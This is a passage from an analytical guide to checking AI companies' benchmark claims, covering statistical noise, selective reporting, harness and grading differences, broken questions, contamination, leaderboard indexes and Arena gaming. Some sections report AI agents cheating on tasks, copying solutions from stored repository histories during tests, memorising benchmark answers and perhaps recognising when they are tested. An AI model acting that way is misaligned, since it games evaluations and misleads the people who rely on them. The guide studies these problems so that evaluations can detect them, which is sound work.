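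Charts can exaggerate small differences. Astra scored 96.0% and Claude Fable 5 scored 92.6% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. In a bar chart that starts at zero, Astra's bar would be 4% taller than Claude's. If the axis started at 90%, it would be more than twice as tall.

### What selection alone can produce

Suppose a company compares its own model with an equally good rival on 20 benchmarks. The measured difference on each test is due to chance, with a standard deviation of 3 points, which is realistic for tests of about 500 questions. The expected average difference over all 20 tests is zero. Now suppose the company publishes only the eight results that most favour its own model.

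A company could test its model against an equally good rival on 20 tests and publish only its eight best results. If the score differences are independent and normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the company's model would have an expected lead of about 2.8 points on the published tests. Even the weakest of the eight results would typically favour it by almost a point. The rival would lead by an average of 1.9 points on the 12 unpublished tests.

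A reader who assumed the eight tests were the whole set would be badly misled. The average of eight unselected differences has a standard deviation of 3/√8, or 1.06 points, so the reader would conclude that luck produces a lead of 2.8 points less than once in a hundred times. If the company left out only the four worst results, the expected lead would fall to 1 point.

The problem is worse with real models, because each has strengths and weaknesses. In September, GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.1 by 12 points on Terminal-Bench-Science and lost to it by 7.8 on Humanity's Last Exam. If two models were equally good on average across 20 benchmarks, but the differences between their scores had a standard deviation of 8 points, the eight benchmarks most favorable to one model would show it ahead by an average of about 7.4 points. Each result would be real and repeatable, but together they would give the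 false impression that this model was better overall.

An outsider seldom knows how many tests a company ran, but can roughly estimate how many it could have reported by looking at the tests in its previous release and in its rivals' latest releases.

But a missing score doesn't prove a bad result, because the test may be saturated, meaning that the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Its successor could at best equal that, so a company has little reason to keep such a test in its tables. The previous model's score is the best clue to why a result is missing. If that model scored 98%, saturation is the most likely explanation. If it scored 57% and a rival scored 65%, as on Humanity's Last Exam, there was plenty of room for improvement, and the analyst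 should ask the company for the result.

### What audits of release documents found

The largest recent audit, *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026), concerns open-weight models. It randomly sampled 40 of the 64 technical reports linked in the documentation of a widely used software library. Only eight of the 40 teams had rerun the rival models under a common set-up, and 22 took some or all of the comparison scores from other reports. Only eight reports included any test by a third party. Copied scores are therefore normal, so an analyst should assume that a rival's score is copied unless the company says otherwise.

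Türkoğlu also checked whether the reports support their claims that a new design or training method was an improvement. Of 73 such claims, 19 came with a controlled test, in which the team trained the model with and without the change and kept everything else the same. Another 20 came with a comparison in which other things changed too, and 34 came with no comparison. A good overall score therefore seldom shows which change produced it. None of the 26 reports from 2024 or later mentions more than one training run.

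Two language models did the coding for this study independently, and a third settled their disagreements. A program checked that each quotation they relied on appeared in the report, but no human has checked their readings. The first two models agreed well on reruns, copied scores and outside tests. The sample leaves out models without a linked paper, which are the least documented, so documentation of open-weight models is probably worse than the study found. The study provides no direct evidence about closed models such as Astra.

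In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk. For most tests, two analysts graded each report separately, then settled their differences with the third author. They also sent their findings to the companies for comment.

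Of STREAM's 23 criteria, at least one report met 16 wholly or partly, but no single test came close. The best-documented test in the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the best in the Opus report 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report 5 of 19. No report included an example question, fully described how the testers had tried to get the best out of the model, or specified what result would have proved the company's conclusion wrong.

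One case in the study shows how such gaps can hide progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, which suggested no improvement. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's makers later used a harder version that required all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have been saturated. A flat result is reassuring on a test of dangerous abilities, so an analyst should check it for saturation as carefully as they would check an advertisement for exaggeration.

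Comparing a model with people can also change how its results look. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which it somewhat outperformed. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and possibly matched them on the other three. These three reports were among the most detailed of their time. They show the quality of reporting in early 2025, but because they all predate STREAM, they cannot show how companies responded to the standard.

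The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, grades whole companies on what they disclose, from training data to the effects of their models on society. In the 2025 edition the average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. The researchers had changed some of the questions and added companies, which may explain part of the fall. On the day of a release, the index is a useful guide to what is normally missing. Most companies disclose little about their training data and computing power, so a reader can infer little about a particular model when its release omits them.

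### A first-day checklist

1. Save the announcement and the system card. OpenAI's cards have a change log, because the company may revise them.
2. Write down the main claim in one sentence, with the models it is compared with and the date of each.
3. Turn every "points higher" and "times better" back into scores. Mark those for which the starting point is missing.
4. Read all the footnotes. Look for special harnesses, extra instructions, excluded tasks and changed time limits.
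5. For each important rival score, find out who measured it and whether it belongs to the model named in the column.
6. Check that both models ran at comparable effort settings, and that each score and its cost come from the same setting.
7. Count the blank cells for the strongest rival. Look up the missing scores elsewhere.
8. Compare the list of tests and their version numbers with the previous release. For each missing test, look up the last score to see whether it was saturated.
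9. See where the axes of the charts begin.
10. Read the system card's summary and risk ratings. Note everything that got worse, and any test of dangerous abilities on which nothing changed.
11. Confirm in the API documentation that the tested model is on sale, under what name and with which limits.
12. Divide the claimed saving into a lower price and lower token use. If the price list can't account for it, find out what does.
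13. Look for an outside measurement from the same day, and compare only scores from the same version of the test.
14. Publish what is established, and name the claims that still need checking.

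## Checking a company's benchmark scores

By reading a release closely, an analyst can learn where a self-reported score came from, but not whether someone else running the test would get a similar score. Honest measurements of the same model usually differ a little, and sometimes by ten points or more. Before suspecting a company of inflating its score, the analyst needs to know how large a gap luck and test conditions can produce.

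### How much of a score is luck

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a measured score. For a test of n questions, each marked right or wrong, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of correct answers. GPQA Diamond, the science test on which companies have long compared their models, has 198 questions. A model that scores 85% has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15/198), or about 2.5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so this one runs from about 80% to 90%.

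If one model scores 85% on a 200-question test and a rival scores 87%, the rival has answered four more questions correctly. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, here about 3.5 points. Two equally good models would therefore differ by two points or more over half the time. The test would need about 2,300 questions for a two-point lead to be significant at the usual 5% level.

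This slightly overstates the uncertainty, because both models answered the same questions and some of the luck cancels out. The standard error depends on how often the models disagree. If the first model got eight questions right that the second missed, and the second got twelve right that the first missed, the standard error of the four-question lead is √20/198, or 2.3 points. The lead is still too small to mean much. Companies rarely publish their answers question by question, so an outsider usually has to use the larger standard error.

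Models also give different answers when asked the same question twice, so testers repeat the test and average the scores. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond. Averaging removes most of the luck in individual answers, but none of the luck in which 198 questions the test's makers chose. A model that always gets 75% of the questions right, always gets 5% wrong, and gets the other 20% right half the time would score 85% on average. Its standard error would be 2.5 points after one run and 2.0 after 16, and more runs would hardly reduce it further. An analyst who treated the 16 runs as 3,168 separate questions would calculate a standard error of 0.6 points, which is far too small.

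Which error to use depends on the claim. If a company says its model is better at science, the choice of questions matters and the standard error stays at about two points. If the analyst only wants to know whether the company's score can be reproduced on the same 198 questions, the choice of questions affects both scores equally and can be ignored. For the model in the example, the remaining chance error is 1.6 points for a single run and 0.4 points for an average of 16 runs.

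### Epoch AI's comparison of GPQA scores

Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores with its own measurements for eight developers, using the best model it had tested from each. It divided each gap by the standard error of its own score (a z-test) and counted a result above 1.96 as significant. The last column shows how large a gap each model would have needed to reach significance.

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Gap | Gap needed |
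|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 6.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 5.3 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 5.3 |

No gap came close to significance, but the data support a weaker conclusion than Epoch's, which was that systematic over-estimation is rare. Of the seven scores that developers reported themselves, six are higher than Epoch's, and the mean gap is 1.1 points. These exclude Mistral, which had not published a GPQA score, so Epoch used one from an outside tester that Mistral endorsed. The test could rarely have detected inflation below about five points, so any of the seven companies could have added three points to an otherwise exact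 score and passed.

The z-test is also the wrong test for this question. Epoch's standard errors, between 2 and 3.2 points, include the variation that comes from which questions happen to be on the benchmark. Both sides used the same questions, so that variation can't explain why their scores differ. Analyzing the seven gaps together is more sensitive. Their standard deviation is about 1 point, so their mean has a standard error of 0.38. The mean gap is three times that, and chance alone would produce a mean gap that large only about 2% of the time.

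So these developers' scores are probably slightly high. One point on GPQA Diamond is about two questions, and a company could gain that honestly with a better prompt, or less honestly by publishing the best of several runs. The same gap would appear if a small weakness in Epoch's set-up made most models miss a question or two.

The comparison also covers only one model per developer. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, while Epoch's 16 runs averaged 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch attributes the gap to different test settings but couldn't identify the exact cause, because companies often don't disclose their prompts. The table is good evidence that developers were not adding five or ten points to the GPQA scores of their best models. It provides little evidence about their other models or about tests that are harder to run.

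### A larger comparison with a larger gap

*Close, But How Close?* is a 2026 project by Sam Donahue, a fellow of the research programme SPAR. It compares self-reported scores with outside scores for the same model on the same benchmark. Across 194 pairs, the self-reported score is 5.0 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.51 to 6.55). Donahue found no significant difference between American and Chinese developers.

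According to SPAR's *How We Built This*, the scores come from Artificial Analysis, Epoch and LLM Stats, a site that collects developers' own figures. The project used language models to match the names of models and benchmarks across the three sources, and to judge whether two scores came from comparable set-ups when the sources didn't record enough to tell. Only 15 benchmarks had enough overlapping data. The project's own audit found 27 problems with the method, including a bias towards reasoning versions of models and arbitrary cut-offs for outliers.

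The project's pages are not fully consistent. The methods page shows a pair with a gap of 0.2 points and describes it as typical of the average bias, which is 25 times as large. The example and the average could both be roughly right if most gaps are tiny and a few are huge. If three-quarters of the pairs had gaps of 0.2 points, the rest would have to average about 19. For the comparison between American and Chinese developers, the main page gives a p-value of 0.29, while *About This Project* (Donahue, 2026) gives 0.13. Neither is significant, but an analyst who quotes these figures should note which page they come from.

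Subtracting five points from every company score would be a mistake. If the pairs are independent, the width of the confidence interval implies that individual gaps have a standard deviation of about 11 points, so many company scores must be lower than the outside ones. The average gap also doesn't show whether companies exaggerate or just test differently, and on some benchmarks differences in testing are easily large enough to explain it.

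### Why honest scores differ

On a simple test such as GPQA Diamond, the prompt now matters little. When Epoch AI tried several prompts and randomness settings on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and repeated runs of a single set-up varied about as much. The harness matters far more when the model has to act. In SWE-bench Verified, the model must find and fix the bugs described in 500 real reports from 12 Python projects, and automatic tests check the fixes. Changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and moved the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, by up to 15.

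A company will naturally use a harness that suits its model. An outsider comparing models usually gives them all the same simple harness, which may not get the best performance out of any of them. Both choices are legitimate, but the resulting scores measure different things and aren't directly comparable.

Outsiders' harnesses can also distort scores. On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI replaced its harness for SWE-bench Verified with one that had better tools and higher limits on text, then retested important models. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that the same models performed significantly better. Anyone who had used the old scores to accuse a company of exaggerating would have been blaming it partly for the shortcomings of Epoch's harness. Epoch's main chart now leaves out the older results, because including them would make the harness change look like progress in the models.

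Even with the better harness, GPT-5.1 scored 68% in Epoch's test, against the 76.3% that OpenAI reported, according to gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026). The standard error of each score is about two points, so luck is unlikely to explain the gap. Epoch left out 16 of the 500 tasks, but that can't explain it either, because Epoch calculates that they could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and probably by far less. gu-log attributes the whole gap to the harness. That is likely, though the two tests may also have differed in how long the model could reason.

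The number of attempts can have an even larger effect. A model with a 30% chance of solving each problem scores 30% with one attempt per problem, but 76% with four attempts if any correct answer counts. Companies sometimes let a model answer each problem many times and submit the most common answer. This can be a sensible way to use a model, but the score isn't comparable with one from a single attempt.

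For open-weight models, Epoch found that the choice of API provider was the largest source of variation. Anyone can host such a model and sell access to it, and some do it badly. Several providers that Epoch tried cut answers off early or returned errors when they received too many requests. At one, asking for more or less reasoning had no effect. If a tester counts failed requests as wrong answers, a 5% failure rate turns a score of 85% into 81%. These faults are worst in the first days after a release, which is when readers most want a result. The format of the request can also matter. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a simulated customer-service test, between its own API format and the common one.

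Grading can also distort scores. Epoch found that Yi-34B-Chat, an older model, scored 15% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from random guessing, because it often put its answers in the wrong format. Other tests use a second language model as the grader, and changing the grader can change the scores. Automatic graders can also be too generous. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), software maintainers reviewed AI-written repairs that had passed the automatic tests, and would have rejected many of them. METR doesn't conclude that the benchmark is useless, and notes that the models had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as human programmers usually do.

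A good way for an outsider to check a test set-up is to reproduce a known score first. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety describes reproducing OpenAI's reported figures for GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's own harness before testing other models on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. This check only works if the tester settles on the method beforehand, because a match isn't independent confirmation if the tester kept adjusting the harness until it produced the company's number.

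The company may change its number after publishing it. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) used archived copies of the GPT-6 Astra announcement to show that five metrics changed within hours. Astra's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) fell from 4.2% to 2%, and its predecessor's fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. The predecessor's rate therefore went from about three times Astra's to nearly five times. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of how the available model performs.

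### The o3 gap

The best-known mismatch between a company's score and an outside one concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard, mostly secret mathematics problems. Epoch runs the benchmark, and OpenAI helped pay for it. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 could solve over 25% of the problems, when every other model was below 2%. It released o3 the following April. Epoch's own result, which TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* dates to 18 April 2025, was about 10%.

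That gap is about four standard errors, so we can rule out luck. BusinessGhana collected the explanations offered at the time. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, let the model compute for longer, or tested it on different problems. OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used a later set of 290. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, said that the public o3 was a different model and that every version on sale used less computing than the one it had tested. An OpenAI employee confirmed that the company had optimised the released model for speed and everyday use.

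The change of problems can't explain the whole gap. A quarter of 180 problems is 45. If the larger set contained all the old problems, a model that solved those 45 and none of the new ones would still have scored 15.5%. The rest of the gap must come from the model, the harness or the computing time. ARC Prize's statement is the best evidence that the model and the computing time contributed, because ARC Prize is an outsider that had tested the earlier version.

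OpenAI's score was probably genuine, but it came from a system that customers never got. In December, OpenAI's research chief said that the company got over 25% with "aggressive test-time compute settings", and the published results also included a lower score that matched what Epoch later found. From this, a careful analyst could have written that an unreleased version of o3 scored between about 10% and 25%, depending on how much computing power it used.

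FrontierMath can no longer separate the best models. Its hardest part, Tier 4, came out in July 2025, when the top score was about 5%. Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) ("The last high wall in AI mathematics has fallen") reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 90.2%. Astra also solved the one problem that no model had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Tier 4 has only 41 secret problems, so Astra's seven-point lead is a difference of three correct answers, 40 to 37.

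### Broken questions

Many FrontierMath problems turned out to contain errors. OpenAI noticed more than expected while testing its models, and Epoch AI began a review. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* records that by May 2026, AI models had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Mathematicians then checked the flags. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that by June, Epoch had corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42%.

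Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, written when GPT-5 was new, pooled more than 120 runs of various models and estimated that even all of them together would probably top out below 70% of the problems. About a third of the problems later turned out to have fatal errors, so much of that limit may have been due to the answer key rather than the models' abilities.

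Broken questions can lower or raise scores. If correct answers are always marked wrong on 30% of the questions, a perfect model scores 70%, and a true gap of ten points between two models looks like seven. Other scores are too high because some tests accept wrong answers.

OpenAI found mostly the first kind when it audited SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and that 59.4% of these tasks had serious faults. In one task, the tests look for a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a working repair fails if it uses another name. The 59.4% applies only to the hard tasks in the audit, and the 82 faulty ones make up 16% of the full 500. That is still well above the 5–10% that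 Epoch had estimated, and the faults remained even though three people had checked every task before the benchmark came out.

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that too. It estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. The best models had already reached 80.3%, but only about 70% of the tasks were sound, so the models must have passed some of the broken ones. Some tests did accept incomplete repairs. Morph, a company that sells coding tools, reports that Scale, the benchmark's maker, released a new version in September with 642 validated tasks.

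These two benchmarks are not unusual. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and found major faults in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was lowest in mathematics (13%) and coding (14%), and above 40% in both medical and safety tests. When people checked 56 of the agent's major findings, they fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. If only 73% of all its major findings were correct, nearly a fifth of the tasks would still have major faults.

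An outsider can look for broken questions without auditing a whole benchmark. The best place to start is the questions that every strong model fails, especially if the models all give the same "wrong" answer. Wang and colleagues have published their findings task by task, so an analyst who has a model's individual results can recalculate its score without the flagged tasks. Removing those tasks raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9% and changed some rankings. These checks require public questions. With a secret test such as FrontierMath, outsiders depend on the owner to find the errors, which took about a year and a half in FrontierMath's case.

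### Contamination

The usual reason for keeping questions secret is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. This can happen without cheating, because companies train on huge amounts of web text, and the bug reports in SWE-bench Verified and their solutions are all online.

OpenAI tested whether models had seen a benchmark's tasks in training by having GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, trying to make them recite details they could only have seen there. All three did so for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one task's description and solution, including line numbers, from only the task's identification number. An outsider can run the same test through an API, and one such answer is enough to prove that a model has seen the task. A model that recites nothing may still have learned from the solution,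 so a negative result is only weak evidence that it hasn't seen the task.

An implausibly high score can also be a warning. OpenAI considered the 82 faulty tasks extremely difficult or impossible even for the best model or human. A model that failed them all could score at most 83.6%. Yet Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* listed Claude Opus 5 at 97% in September 2026, using a standard harness. If Vals ran all 500 tasks, Opus 5 failed only 15, so it passed at least 67 of the 82. It may have memorized the solutions or inferred what the tests required from each project's conventions, or OpenAI may have been too pessimistic. Memorization certainly contributes to some models' scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had thought almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning mentioned the later software version that introduced the required feature. Vals no longer runs the benchmark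 on new models, and Epoch labels it "Flawed".

Another method is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether scores fall. *Why the Leaderboard Lies* gives the example of GSM1k, a new set of school mathematics problems matched to an older test. It reports that several families of models did markedly worse on the new set. AI Productivity's *SWE-rebench February Results* compares SWE-bench Verified with a test made from bug reports filed in early 2026. The top six models were within 1.3 points of one another on the old test, but nearly six points apart on the new one. AI Productivity takes this as a sign of contamination. It could be, but models also bunch together near the top of an easy or faulty test, and a small test spreads them out by chance. One model dropping much further than others of similar strength would be better evidence of contamination.

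Fresh tests can detect only heavy contamination. A model that would score 70% on unseen questions scores 73% if it has memorised the answers to a tenth of the test. For that three-point gap to equal two standard errors, the old and new tests would each need about 1,800 questions.

Comparing scores on public and private questions can mislead for the same reason as comparing scores on old and new ones, because the two sets may not be equally hard. Morph lists Muse Spark 1.1 at 61.5% on Scale's public SWE-Bench Pro tasks and 51.5% on its private ones. Contamination could explain the ten-point drop, but the private tasks, which come from commercial software, may be harder.

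Models can also find answers during the test if the test environment exposes them, even when the training data isn't contaminated. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-Bench Pro before OpenAI's audit because some models were copying solutions from the projects' stored histories. Epoch prevents this in its runs of SWE-bench Verified by deleting the later history and blocking internet access. An analyst who has the transcripts can search them for commands that read the history or open a web page with the answer.

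FrontierMath Erdős, one of Epoch's newer tests, avoids most of these problems by using questions that nobody had answered. It consists of 68 open problems from the collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model must write a complete proof in Lean, so there is no answer key that could leak or be wrong, although someone could still translate a problem into Lean incorrectly. Epoch gives each model one try at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two in September. By 29 October, people or AI models had solved 17 of the problems. The first of those solutions appeared after June, and no model that Epoch had tested by 29 October had a published training cutoff later than June. Later models may well have been trained on the solutions.

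## Using outside leaderboards and running your own tests

Outside testers can run every model on the same tasks with the same software, which no company does for its release table. Analysts most often quote composite indexes and Arena's ranking, which comes from users' votes. Each supports a narrower conclusion than a reader might draw from its headline number, so it helps to know how the testers produce it. An analyst needs a private test for anything the leaderboards don't cover.

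### Two composite indexes

Artificial Analysis scores models from 0 to 100 on its Intelligence Index. The current version, 5.0.1, is a weighted average of nine tests in four categories, and each category counts for a quarter. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the tasks and weights:

| Category | Test | Tasks | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase: business projects with thousands of files | 91 | 15% |
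| | AutomationBench-AA: office workflows across several apps | 657 | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf: questions about long professional documents | 100 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0: changes to open-source projects | 132 | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0: work on a computer's command line | 66 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science: the same for scientific work | 70 | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset: research-level physics | 40 | 10% |
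| General | AA-Omniscience: factual knowledge and admitting ignorance | 3,000 | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond: hard academic questions | 1,000 | 10% |

The index is good for roughly ranking models tested under the same version, but it is a poor guide to any one use. Raschka (2026), who keeps an online gallery of model designs, lists Mistral Large 4 at 26 overall, but at about 41 for knowledge work and 13 for science. A laboratory and a law office would therefore need different numbers.

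Small leads on the index also mean less than its one-point margin of error suggests. That margin leaves out the element of chance in which tasks were chosen, and tests with 132 tasks or fewer make up 70% of the index's weight. If a model solves half the tasks in every test, and always the same half, the choice of tasks alone gives its index score a standard error of about 1.7 points (treating AA-Briefcase as a pass-or-fail test). Some of this error cancels out when two models face the same tasks, but a one-point lead is still weak evidence that one model is better.

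Epoch AI builds its Capabilities Index differently, because it wants to compare models years apart. The index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, and no model has taken all of them, so a plain average would be meaningless. Epoch instead gives each model an ability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and chooses the values that best fit this formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

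Suppose an old model scores 80% on an easy test and a newer one scores 98%. On a harder test, the newer model scores 40% and the latest model scores 75%. If both tests have a slope of 1, the formula puts the newer model 2.5 units above the old one and the latest 1.5 units above that. The latest is therefore 4 units ahead of the old model, although they never took the same test.

This makes Epoch's index the better choice for long-term trends, but it depends more on other people's numbers. Epoch runs 13 of the 59 benchmarks itself, takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards and uses developers' own figures for the other 14, most of which are old tests such as MMLU. A model needs only four scores to be included. When a model has several scores on one benchmark, Epoch takes the highest, which favours models that people have tested often. Epoch also corrects for known faults in benchmarks.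 The old FrontierMath had many broken problems, so a raw score of 50% on its first three tiers counts as 88%. Whenever Epoch adds results, it has to refit its whole statistical model, which can slightly change the scores of old AI models.

### Comparing scores across versions

Artificial Analysis released nine versions of its index in 2026, four of them in September. These revisions can change a model's score even when the model stays the same. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a score of 64.9 when it was released on 9 June. A week later the score was 60, because Artificial Analysis (2026) had moved to version 4.1, which upgraded three tests, dropped one that the best models had mastered, and changed the weights. By Artificial Analysis' report of 1 September (2026), the score was 62. New grading models probably account for part of that rise. When Artificial Analysis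 (2026) introduced them in August, along with a corrected version of one test, most models' scores moved by less than a point, but one gained 2.7.

The break in January was much larger. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reports that the top score was 73 under the old version and 50 or less under the new one. A single trend line through both versions would wrongly show a sharp drop in AI capability.

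To get round this, an analyst can compare the gaps between models that were tested on both versions. Fable 5 led OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by about five points before the June change and by five points after it, so the change barely affected their relative standing. The gap won't always stay the same, since a new test can suit one model better than another. A model may also have no score on the new version. Raschka stores each score with its version and the date he copied it, and leaves a blank where a model has no score on the current version. On 2 November, 87 of the models in his gallery had a page at Artificial Analysis, but only 15 of them had a score on version 5.0.

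The testers have good reason to keep changing the tests. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found nearly half of 60 benchmarks saturated, meaning that the top five models scored too closely to tell apart. That share is less certain than it sounds because it depends on an unusual way of calculating standard errors. To stop huge benchmarks from dominating, the researchers replaced the number of questions in the usual formula with its square root. If the first and fifth models score 95% and 90% on 400 questions, the gap is 2.7 standard errors by the usual formula and 0.6 by theirs. Switching to the usual formula moved over four-fifths of the benchmarks to a different grade on the study's five-grade scale.

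Akhtar and colleagues also found that keeping test data private did little to delay saturation, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private. According to a post that The Code archived, Artificial Analysis raised the weight of tests with private tasks or answers from 40% to 45% in September to prevent gaming.

### Arena's votes and the disputes of 2025

Arena, which began as Chatbot Arena and was known as LMArena in 2025, ranks models by popularity. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. It converts the votes into ratings on a scale like the one used in chess, where a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. The ratings are good evidence of which answers visitors prefer but much weaker evidence of which answers are correct, because few voters check and many prefer long,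 friendly, neatly formatted answers.

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, and advertised second place on Arena. The model in second place was an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. Arena published over 2,000 of the experimental version's matches, said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and changed its rules. It then tested the released version, which ranked 32nd.

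Later that month, Singh and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went well beyond Meta. The researchers came from Cohere, a developer with models on the leaderboard, and from several universities and research institutes. They said that a few large companies could test many private variants on Arena and publish only the best score, and that Meta had tested 27 before Llama 4. They also estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, which a company can use to train models that voters like.

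Arena replied that the paper contained factual errors. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models was public and that any developer could run such tests, though some chose to run more than others. It also argued that picking the best variant brings only a small advantage, which fades as new votes come in.

Arena was right about the effect of luck. With 3,000 votes per variant, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points. The best of 27 equally good variants would be rated about 13 points too high, which corresponds to a 52% win rate, and new votes would correct the error. But real variants differ, so a company that tries 27 will find one that voters truly prefer, and new votes won't remove that advantage. If the company then releases a different version, the rating applies to a model that nobody can use. Meta did this, and its fall from second place to 32nd was far too large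 to be explained by luck.

If a company tested many variants at once, Arena has since begun to mark the model's rating as provisional until enough votes arrive after the release. It also corrects its default ranking for length and formatting. Its newer Agent Arena has models carry out users' real tasks with web search, files and a command line. This ranking measures how much better a model's results are than the average model's, instead of counting wins (Arena, 2026). That should reward finished work more than a pleasing style, but the tasks still come from whoever visits the site.

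### Testing through anonymous accounts

Llama 4 was a public example of a problem that testers with early access also face. The model a company lets them test privately might be stronger than the one customers will get, or it might be the same model with more computing power.

Artificial Analysis has what Hill-Smith described to Latent Space as a "mystery shopper policy". Its staff register accounts that don't use the company's own domain, then run both the ability and speed tests as if they were ordinary customers. The AI companies know about the policy but can't tell which accounts are involved. Hill-Smith said none had ever objected, because each wants to be sure its competitors aren't cheating.

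The policy can only expose differences larger than the noise. If two index scores are each accurate to within a point, they have to differ by about 1.4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A company set on cheating could also recognise a famous public benchmark sent from an anonymous account, so the check works best with private tasks. An analyst with early access can easily copy the method by saving the answers from the private connection and sending the same prompts from a personal account after the release.

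### Measuring conduct

Another kind of leaderboard measures whether models misbehave when they have the chance. In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the high end, xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

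Companies rarely publish comparisons like the tracker's. The gap between the best and worst models is too wide to be due to chance, but the order among the best is less certain. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 has a rate of 4%, so a single scenario could account for the gap between Fable and Astra. Astra's tendency to recognise tests may also have lowered its rate. The results justify closer supervision of the models at the bottom, but they can't be used to predict how often any of the models will cheat in a reader's own work, where the tasks and the incentives to cheat are different.

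### Claude Fable 5

The release of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 forced testers to decide what they were measuring. Fable 5 used the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic did not release to the public, but with extra safeguards. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the education company DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, reported that automatic classifiers screened each prompt for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI development. Flagged prompts never reached Fable. In Anthropic's own apps, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered them instead. Through the API, the tester got a refusal and could either send the prompt to Opus or count it as a failure.

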